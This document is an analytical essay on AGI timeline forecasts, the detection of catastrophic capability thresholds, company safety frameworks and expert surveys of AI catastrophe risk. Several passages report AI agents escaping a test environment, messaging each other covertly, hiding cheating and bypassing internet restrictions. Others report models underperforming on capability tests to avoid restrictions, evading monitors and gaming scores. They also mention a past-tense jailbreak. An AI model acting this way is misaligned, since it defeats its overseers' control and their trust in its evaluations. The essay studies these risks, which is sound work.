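The AI Futures Project's dates moved several times in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland brought his forward from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that METR's task lengths were doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and reduced the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years to one. At his new doubling time of four months, that reduction alone brings the date forward by 4 × log₂(3), or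 about six months.

Forecasts moved only slightly earlier in August, but much earlier in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

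The November forecast is the newest and the most alarming, but it depends heavily on a rough estimate for one company. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because of the urgency and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusion. Like all the group's forecasts since August, this one is conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no substantial deliberate slowdown, so anyone who expects new laws or long pauses in training would have reason to expect later dates.

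Ord's milestone is much more demanding. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he calls it the "deadline for alignment", because AI systems could by then take over the world if they wanted to. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks arrival within nine months is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

### Do forecasters disagree about words or about progress?

Asking the same people about different milestones shows how much definitions affect forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Much of this 69-year gap must come from the wording, since a machine that was better than people at every task could presumably do every job. Even careful work can define a milestone inconsistently. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most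 of their review and then checked it, describe the survey's first milestone as outperforming humans at every task in their summary, but as doing most jobs as well as a typical human in a later chapter.

People with different beliefs about AI can give very different forecasts for the same milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard mathematical questions, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. There is little ambiguity about what counts as solving one of these problems, so most of this disagreement must be about what AI will be able to do.

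Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts differed by two years in April, although they used the same milestone, the same model and most of the same evidence. They chose different values for some of the model's inputs. Beyond that, Lifland thought their biggest difference was intuition, according to a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog. Kokotajlo thought recent progress in coding agents, if extended, seemed to lead to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland thought it would probably take longer. Forecasters from different groups disagree more. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs was 2027, while Erdil's median for automating all remote work is 2045. Their definitions are nearly the same, and although they made the forecasts at different times, most of the 18-year gap must reflect different beliefs about progress.

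Sarma and colleagues trace such differences to a few questions. Forecasters with early dates tend to think that larger versions of today's systems, with modest improvements, will be enough. Those with later dates expect AGI to require new ideas, such as ways to give AI a better understanding of cause and effect. Forecasters also disagree about how much AI will accelerate its own development and how quickly companies will adopt it. Because adoption could be slow, a forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

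### What one date leaves out

Ord's essay for Forethought examines the distribution that Kokotajlo had published by March 2026 for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and he gives an 80% chance of arrival between 2027 and some time after 2050.

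Ord divides the distribution by US presidential term. The last column below adds the hazard for each term, which is the chance that the AI arrives in that term if it has not arrived earlier.

| Term | Chance of arrival in this term | Chance if it has not arrived earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 35/72, or about 49% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 13/37, or about 35% |
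| Later | 24% | |

Most people who hear "2030" will understand something like "between 2029 and 2031", which is a narrower range than Kokotajlo's forecast supports. The whole four-year term that contains his median has only 35% of the probability, so a government that planned for that term alone would be wrong about two times in three on his own numbers. The last column shows that if the next term also passed without such an AI, he should become less confident that it was about to arrive. One reason is that the AI Futures Project expects computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the remaining probability over a long period.

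Public reaction to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, shows how people can focus on a single year and overlook the range of dates in a forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Ord worried that people would dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passed uneventfully. Since then, Kokotajlo's median for top-expert AI has moved to 2030, and the group has returned to 2027 for the narrower milestone of automated research. Someone who followed only the headline year might conclude that the forecasters kept changing their minds, although all of these dates were plausible on a broad distribution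 from the start.

A single date can also make two people appear to disagree when they do not. One may warn that AI could transform the world within a few years, while the other says it is more likely to take 10 or 20 years. Ord believes both, since he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years.

### Does expert disagreement call for a broad distribution?

Ord concludes that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His main argument is that many well-informed people have looked at the evidence and still disagree. Anyone confident of a narrow range of years must think that those who disagree have almost no chance of being right. But when two equally capable people disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time. He adds that most experts already have broad distributions. Epoch AI, a research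 organisation that tracks AI progress, compared leading estimates in 2023, and each had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

The first argument has a simple mathematical form. Suppose three experts' distributions have means of 2030, 2038 and 2046, and each has a standard deviation of six years. Someone who trusts them equally can average the distributions, and the variance of the result is

average variance within the forecasts + variance between their means = 36 + 42.7 ≈ 79.

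The standard deviation is the square root of this variance, or about 8.9 years. The disagreement makes the combined distribution about 50% wider than any one expert's.

The experts may not be equally reliable. In the example, giving the first expert 80% of the weight and the others 10% each moves the mean to 2032 but only reduces the standard deviation to about 7.9 years. Bringing it back to six years would require ignoring the other two almost completely. That would be hard to justify, because nobody has yet been right or wrong about the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers against "superforecasters", who have excellent records on other questions but less knowledge of AI.

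There is partial evidence about which forecasters are more reliable. In August 2026, sixteen months after *AI 2027* was published, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as in that scenario. This is a respectable result, and it should increase trust in these forecasters relative to anyone who expected AI to stall. It does not test the later part of their forecast, in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development.

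The experts' forecasts are not independent. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them into the same errors. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for uplift partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher, and his group gives some weight to predictions by employees of AI companies. If everyone makes the same mistake, averaging their forecasts will not remove it. The real uncertainty is then larger than the disagreement suggests, which supports Ord's case for broad forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also claim that the move towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears in several independent methods, but this claim is weaker because panels, platforms and modellers were all reacting to the same new AI systems.

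The strongest reason to depart from the average forecast is that forecasters may have been too slow to change their minds. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. People who can predict which way they will revise a forecast should revise it already, so a long series of changes in one direction is suspicious, especially since each year without AGI should, by itself, push the median slightly later. If forecasters reacted too cautiously to a series of surprises, today's dates may still be too late.

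Recent revisions have been less one-sided. Kokotajlo's dates became later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, while Erdil's have become earlier since 2023. Forecasters have also made the opposite error of predicting AGI too early. They used to expect it in 15 to 25 years, and much of that time passed without it. Suspecting that forecasters react slowly is a reason to move some probability to earlier years, but a poor reason for a narrow distribution, because nobody knows how large the correction should be.

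Ord's argument therefore survives these objections, but it is more useful for deciding how wide a distribution should be than where to centre it. In March, Kokotajlo gave top-expert AI more than a 50% chance of arriving within five years, while Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance. The milestones differ, but anyone deciding how to divide effort between early and late arrival would still need to choose between figures like these.

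### From the arrival of a capability to the moment of danger

Even a perfect forecast of when AGI will arrive would not establish when a catastrophe would occur, because a capability may take a long time to spread beyond the company that developed it and affect society. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after they began adopting electricity. But the delay can also be short. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a very capable system might help speed up its own adoption.

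Ord told Wiblin that a superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. It could take six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the work. Such a delay, like slow adoption, protects less against a catastrophe than against sudden economic change. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI could pose serious biological and cyber risks before it meets any definition of AGI.

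To turn a forecast of arrival into a forecast of danger, one would have to add up, over every possible year of arrival,

P(arrival in that year) × P(danger has begun by the target date, given arrival in that year).

Based on Kokotajlo's figures, the chance of entering the dangerous period before January 2029 depends heavily on when the danger begins relative to the arrival of top-expert AI. The chance would be 28% if the danger began when top-expert AI arrived, and zero if it began four years later. If narrower systems became dangerous four years before top-expert AI arrived, the chance would be 63%, because any arrival before January 2033 would count.

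## Could we tell that a threshold was near before crossing it?

Vague forecasts would matter less if people could see a catastrophic threshold coming and stop before crossing it. The evidence most people cite first is that every generation of AI so far has arrived without a catastrophe. What we can learn from that record depends on where we expected the threshold to be.

### What a safe record teaches

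Suppose AI advances through a series of capability levels, and crossing a threshold would cause an obvious catastrophe at once. Someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a threshold exists. If it does, it is equally likely to be at each of the next ten levels, so each level starts with a 5% chance of being the fatal one. Then six levels pass safely. That eliminates 6 × 5% = 30% of the original probability. What remains is the 50% chance that there was never a threshold and a 20% chance that it is at one of the last four levels. Dividing by the 70% that is left gives

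P(a threshold exists) = 0.20 / 0.70 ≈ 29%

P(catastrophe at the seventh level) = 0.05 / 0.70 ≈ 7%.

This person should now think that a threshold is less likely to exist, but that the next step is more likely to cross one, because only four places remain where it could be. After nine safe levels, both probabilities would be about 9%.

The rise in risk depends on assuming that the threshold was equally likely to be at any of the ten levels. The table keeps the 50% chance that a threshold exists and changes only its likely position.

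| If a threshold exists, where is it? | Risk of the first step | Belief that it exists after six safe levels | Risk of the seventh step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at each of ten levels | 5% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Ten times as likely at level ten as at level one, rising evenly | 0.9% | 38% | 7.9% |
| Ten times as likely at level one as at level ten, falling evenly | 9.1% | 15% | 6.2% |
| A 10% chance at each new level if not already passed, with no last level | 5% | 35% | 3.5% |

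In general, let p be the initial probability that a threshold exists, f(n) the chance that it is at level n if it exists, and F(n) the chance that it is somewhere in the first n levels. The risk of the next step is

r(n+1) = p × f(n+1) / [1 − p × F(n)].

Each level passed safely makes the denominator smaller, which raises the risk of the next step. The next step is safer than the last only if f falls between the two levels by a larger percentage than the risk just survived.

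No data can show which row of the table is right, but the usual argument for a threshold supports the second row. In that argument, the danger lies near the point where AI can do research without people or overpower them. Nobody who accepts the argument expected the chatbots of 2022 to seize power, so the fact that they didn't is hardly evidence against it.

Philosophers also dispute whether survival is any evidence about risk when the alternative is extinction. Nobody would be left to record human extinction, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this biases estimates of how often such disasters happen. On an extreme version of the view, six safe levels would leave belief in a threshold at 50%. The threshold could only be at one of the four remaining levels, so the risk of the next step would be 0.5 × 1/4, or 12.5%. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*,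 Thomas (2024) denies that this bias exists. A thought experiment by John Leslie also supports the ordinary calculation. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen could never have observed his own death, but he is still right to suspect that they missed on purpose. The dispute matters less for disasters that leave people alive to record them.

### Why companies "cannot rule out" a crossing

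AI companies test their models for abilities that might lead to a catastrophe, since they can't test for the catastrophe itself. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The frameworks differ in which risks they cover, how they define capability thresholds and what the company must do when a model reaches one.

A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can. A model that fails may be unable to do it, or the testers may have used the wrong instructions, given it too few tools or stopped too soon. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is above a threshold, and its tests would detect 70% of models that were, without any false alarms. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model is above the threshold is still

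(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 11%.

To bring it below 1%, the tests would have to detect about 98% of such models. Nobody knows the true detection rate, because checking it requires models known to be above a threshold, and there are few of them. Some thresholds are also defined by what a person could do with the model's help, and testing that directly could mean asking people to carry out parts of weapons development.

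Companies often conclude that they "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The wording is honest but hard to use in a risk estimate, since a company might say this whether it thought the probability was 2% or 60%.

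OpenAI's safety policy has a "High" level for abilities that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" level for abilities that could open unprecedented new ones. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and two days later it began the release, as *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes. The designation came before the release, so in that sense the policy worked as a warning. But Astra already existed, so any danger from training it or using it inside the company came before the designation.

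On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. Both judgements may be correct. A model can become considerably more dangerous while staying below a company's threshold, and whether it has crossed depends partly on how the company defines that threshold.

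### What a quiet crossing shows

No catastrophe occurred in the first weeks after Astra's release. OpenAI's threshold may be well below the catastrophic one. The safeguards may also have worked, since the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and OpenAI limited the full abilities to a small group of testers. Or the model might be able to enable a catastrophe, but nobody had yet tried to cause one. A few weeks without a catastrophe are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Even if the hazard had jumped to 2% a month, there would be a 98% chance of seeing no catastrophe in the first month.

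This weakens the safe-record calculation, which assumed that a crossing would be obvious. Return to the ten equally likely levels, but suppose that half of all crossings cause no visible harm for some time. Six quiet levels are now compatible with no threshold (50%), a threshold still ahead (20%), or one that the world has already crossed without noticing (half of 30%, or 15%). The chance that the world has already crossed it is

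0.15 / (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.15) ≈ 18%.

The chance of crossing the threshold at the next level is only about 6%. Someone who looked only ahead would miss the larger danger, which is that we have already crossed it. In this version, too, stopping at the sixth level would not be enough to make the world safe, because people might also need to withdraw access they had already given.

### Where the measurements run out

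A test can't warn that a threshold is near if the threshold lies above the range it can reliably measure. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, has reached the top of its reliable range. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the horizon doubles every four months, a model at 64 hours is eight months of progress ahead of a model at 16 hours, but the current tasks can't reliably distinguish the two. Longer tasks would extend the range, but they are slow to prepare because timing a skilled person on a month's work takes a month.

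Extending the scale would not solve the other problems that Bengio and colleagues describe as an "evaluation gap". Many tests do not measure the ability they are meant to, because a model can find a shortcut to the right answer. Good scores also do not guarantee good behaviour in use. In one study, models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than more reliable models, with errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on standard tests. Testers also cannot think of every way a system might fail. For example, researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

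Models may also behave differently because they are being tested, and some now regularly recognise test prompts. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Capability thresholds also tie restrictions to high scores. Evaluators are designing tests to catch this behaviour, but early attempts have only reduced it, and penalising it can lead models to produce outputs that evade monitoring.

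There is even less evidence to help detect thresholds in society, such as the one in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario. Bengio and colleagues call it highly speculative that small losses of human skill and judgement could together reach such a threshold, and note that no empirical methods exist for detecting or measuring these combined effects.

Expert assessments can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, and that agents could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation it would require. Their judgement about loss of control may still be right, but the events of July made their judgement about autonomous operation look less certain.

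### The Hugging Face incident as a warning

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their supposedly sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, Lovely calls the incident the clearest case yet of a "warning shot", an event that indicates more severe threats to come.

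How much such an event should change an estimate depends on how much more likely the event would be if a threshold were near than if it were far away. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that a threshold is near. If the event was twice as likely with a threshold near, their estimate should rise to 33%, and if it was eight times as likely, to 67%. If the event was equally likely either way, the estimate should stay at 20%.

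The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gives the incident a great deal of weight. According to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, both large, were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not seek complete control. Christiano still worries because, in his view, current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and penalising the cheating sometimes makes it cleverer. If so, a company could remove the visible warning signs while the danger remained.

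Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which claims no special knowledge of AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It still considers their secret communication, disobeyed instructions and covered-up cheating worrying, because software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. The lack of evidence for volition is a good reply to claims about machine desires but a weaker one to Christiano, whose argument needs only a system that reliably does whatever raises its score.

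A better objection is that the agents were taking a hacking test, so one would expect them to hack whether or not a threshold was near. Lovely notes that their exact instructions matter, because they could show whether the agents took an order to demonstrate hacking too far or cheated in a new and more dangerous way. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored, which suggests cheating. On that evidence, the incident is better evidence of how poorly developers can contain their systems than of how close those systems are to being able to take over.

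### Will warnings prompt correction?

Optimists expect incidents like this to make the world safer. A *New York Times* editorial, quoted in Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, compared AI with nuclear weapons and argued that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". The economist Noah Smith, interviewed in Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, thinks that incidents of rogue AI lower the risk, and expects society to respond after some early difficulties.

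OpenAI's behaviour gives this view some support. The July incident was a warning that led the company to suspend part of its training of new models for two weeks, but this correction was not sufficient. On 20 September, as the Press Trust of India reported, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and the company paused more of its work.

Prospect objects that the editorial's argument depends mostly on the words "once it decides to", because society must first recognise the danger. The essay draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that people's ability to build things far exceeds their ability to imagine the consequences. People may know that a technology could kill everyone and still not feel this as a reason to act. Loss of control of AI is especially hard to picture because there is no image of it comparable to the mushroom cloud.

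Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, expect that a sufficiently deadly AI accident would bring about direct talks between the American and Chinese presidents. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris imagines 93 million people losing power for a month and two million of them dying. That warning would itself be a catastrophe by most definitions, and it would come in time only if the point of no return were still ahead. Even then, Jeremie Harris says, nobody yet has the technology to verify that China had stopped.

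A warning is useful only if it leaves people enough time to notice it, agree on what it means and act before the threshold is crossed. Noticing alone can take days. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The remaining time could also be short. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that Go programs went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. This shows that a system can pass through the human range too quickly for the first sign of professional-level ability to give much warning. Go is a poor model for most work, though, because its rules are fixed and a program can play itself millions of times.

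### Irving's argument that the answers come too late

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argues that the most fundamental disputes about AI's future and safety will stay unresolved until it is too late to change course (Irving, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, TIME, 3 October 2026). His own rough estimate of the danger reflects those disputes. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, so they have to act while still uncertain.

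Irving explained the reasoning behind this in an interview with 80,000 Hours. While AI systems are less able than people, their supervisors can usually tell whether the work is good and correct it. Once the systems are more able, they increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. The decisive question is what happens then, but every experiment so far was done on systems less able than people. Irving recalled a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022 that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The team could see the problem and fix it. Developers can always try again if a system isn't capable enough, but a serious enough failure of control might not allow a second attempt.

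Optimists reply that good behaviour will carry over as models improve. Irving traces this view to Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. The two were already arguing about it at OpenAI around 2018. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better but thinks developers rely on this too much. The DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah offers another reply, that training on tasks of a week or a month would not teach a model to take over the world because a takeover could not succeed in so short a time. Irving calls this "a completely wrong argument", because many short tasks can be combined into a long plan.

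Ajeya Cotra is more hopeful about agreement, but she also thinks science is slow. In *Science and speculation* (2026), she recalls that Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before scientists reached a consensus. AI research can be out of date before it is finished. A METR experiment found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed some programmers down. When METR tried to repeat it with later tools, the design failed because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their usual tasks without AI.

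Yet evidence has already settled several old disputes. People once argued about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without human approval, and all of these have now happened. There are also thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and evading safeguards. Cotra thinks scientists might agree enough to justify serious technical standards in time, partly because the rapid progress that makes AI dangerous could also speed up their research.

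The disputes Cotra lists were about what people would do with AI. Events could settle them without anyone building a system more capable than its supervisors, which is not true of Irving's question. But standards for containing agents or reporting incidents do not depend on the answer to that question, so Cotra could be right about those standards even if Irving is right about the rest. Irving hopes to learn something in advance. His new organisation, Resolution, plans to use mathematics and scaled-down experiments to imitate the problem of supervising a more capable system. A proof that one of the main methods of control must fail would provide a warning without an accident having to happen first.

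## How severe and how likely do experts think a catastrophe is, and can the numbers be trusted?

Nearly every published estimate of catastrophic AI risk comes from asking people for their judgement. To interpret one, a reader needs to know how much harm the question described, what period it covered, who answered, and what they had to assume about safeguards or the pace of AI development.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts for the MIT AI Risk Initiative in late 2025. Their paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, covers 24 kinds of AI risk, from false information to cyberattacks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports predictions its standing panel made in May and June 2026. In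 December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, but it published the results only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The oldest figures in the table come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022.

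| Survey | Harm caused by AI | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, for each of 24 risks separately | By late 2030 | No new safeguards | Mean of at least 10% for each of 18 risks; highest 21.5% |
| The same experts | The same | By late 2030 | Pragmatic safeguards | Mean above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24 |
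| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | An event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By the end of 2050 | None | Median 62% |
| The same experts | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Median 2% |
| The same experts | The same | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | Median 10% |
| AI Impacts, via Portfolio | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Not stated | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
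| Cybernews, via Alliancy | A catastrophe | This century | None | More than four in ten respondents gave at least 10% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years; extinction | By 2100 | None | Medians 12% and 3% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | The same two outcomes | By 2100 | None | Medians 2.13% and 0.38% |

### What the 10% figures refer to

The 10% figure recurs in these surveys, but it refers to a different event each time. NDTV reported that the MIT study gave a 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years. The panel actually gave at least 10% to each of 18 risks. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe cannot be lower than the highest single figure, 21.5%. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, that chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. They are far from independent,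 since a model that helped someone make a bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Readers therefore cannot tell from the separate answers what the panel thought about AI as a whole.

The study's definition of catastrophe also covers very different events. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so an AI-driven disaster on that scale would count, as would one that killed a million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. They suggest that an authoritarian regime nobody could remove, which also qualifies, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Two experts could both estimate 20%, one imagining a costly banking failure and the other a pandemic, and the average would not reflect the difference.

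The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides a rough check. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that an event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance of such an event by 2031. The MIT panel gave 21.5% to a single risk over almost the same period, although its threshold was far more deaths. Part of this difference may come from intangible harms, which only the MIT panel counted, and from the use of means instead of medians. Any remaining difference would be a real disagreement between the panels.

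The institute's panel expects most AI disasters to be far smaller than a global catastrophe. Forecasters most often expected them to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The median expert gave a 1% chance that an event kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and a 5% chance if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The figures for 2100 are 2% and 10%, so someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the risk by then at 6%. People who agree about how dangerous each scenario is can therefore give different estimates of the overall risk because they disagree about timelines.

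AI Impacts asked about disempowerment as well as extinction, but people often leave out disempowerment when they cite the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Some respondents may have been thinking mainly of a future in which people survive but are disempowered, so the median for extinction alone could be lower.

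The median in this survey doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose much less, from 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and only 51% of respondents in 2024 gave 10% or more, so a small shift in opinion was probably enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

A larger problem is that only about 10% of the 19,874 invitations led to a response. If the people who did not respond would have given a mean of 5%, the mean for everyone invited would be

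0.1 × 18.3% + 0.9 × 5% ≈ 6.3%.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are. Nobody knows how the non-respondents would have answered, and their absence could bias the results in either direction. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. The safest conclusion is that the concern extends beyond a handful of alarmists, since about 760 researchers with publications at leading venues put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, whatever the non-respondents think.

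Repetition can make a number look better supported than it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The models had probably seen published surveys during training, so their agreement adds no independent evidence. People read the surveys too, and some of their answers may also repeat earlier results.

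### Personal estimates

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone, several well-known researchers gave their own figures for the risk. These are personal views, and none comes with a calculation that others could check.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him, NDTV reports. Irving compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, without giving a time frame, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the chance was at least 10%, a figure he called absurdly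 high.

Some estimates depend on what people do next. Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Christiano gave no number but warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

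Personal estimates like these are a poor guide to what researchers in general believe. Irving and Nanda were interviewed by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative. People who agree to talk about extinction usually already have views on it. For example, the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the discussion began. *The AI Risk Spectrum* records older lists of famous people's estimates, which range from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

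Those who give low figures often doubt that software could overcome the practical obstacles to killing everyone. Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a second doctorate in microbiology, points out in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a virus has to come together in the right order and under the right conditions, and that one misplaced piece ruins it. Optimists interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* say that even a very powerful AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. These are good reasons to doubt that extinction would be quick or easy, but they are less relevant to permanent disempowerment, which could happen without a virus.

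News reports can also misstate a person's estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger as saying "the next decade" but then treats this as a claim about 2030. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. The same risk by the end of 2030 would be about 2.4% a year, so the error more than doubles the annual risk implied by Hubinger's estimate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

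The 2022 tournament tested whether experts and superforecasters would agree if they had months to discuss their reasons. Its 169 participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, later in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments. The organisers paid prizes for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. Because a correct forecast of extinction could not be rewarded after the event, they scored the long-range questions partly by how well participants predicted one another's forecasts.

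The median expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction from AI, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought an AI catastrophe was to end in extinction, which is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The experts thought a catastrophe was more than five times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the groups differed only slightly on how likely one was to end in extinction.

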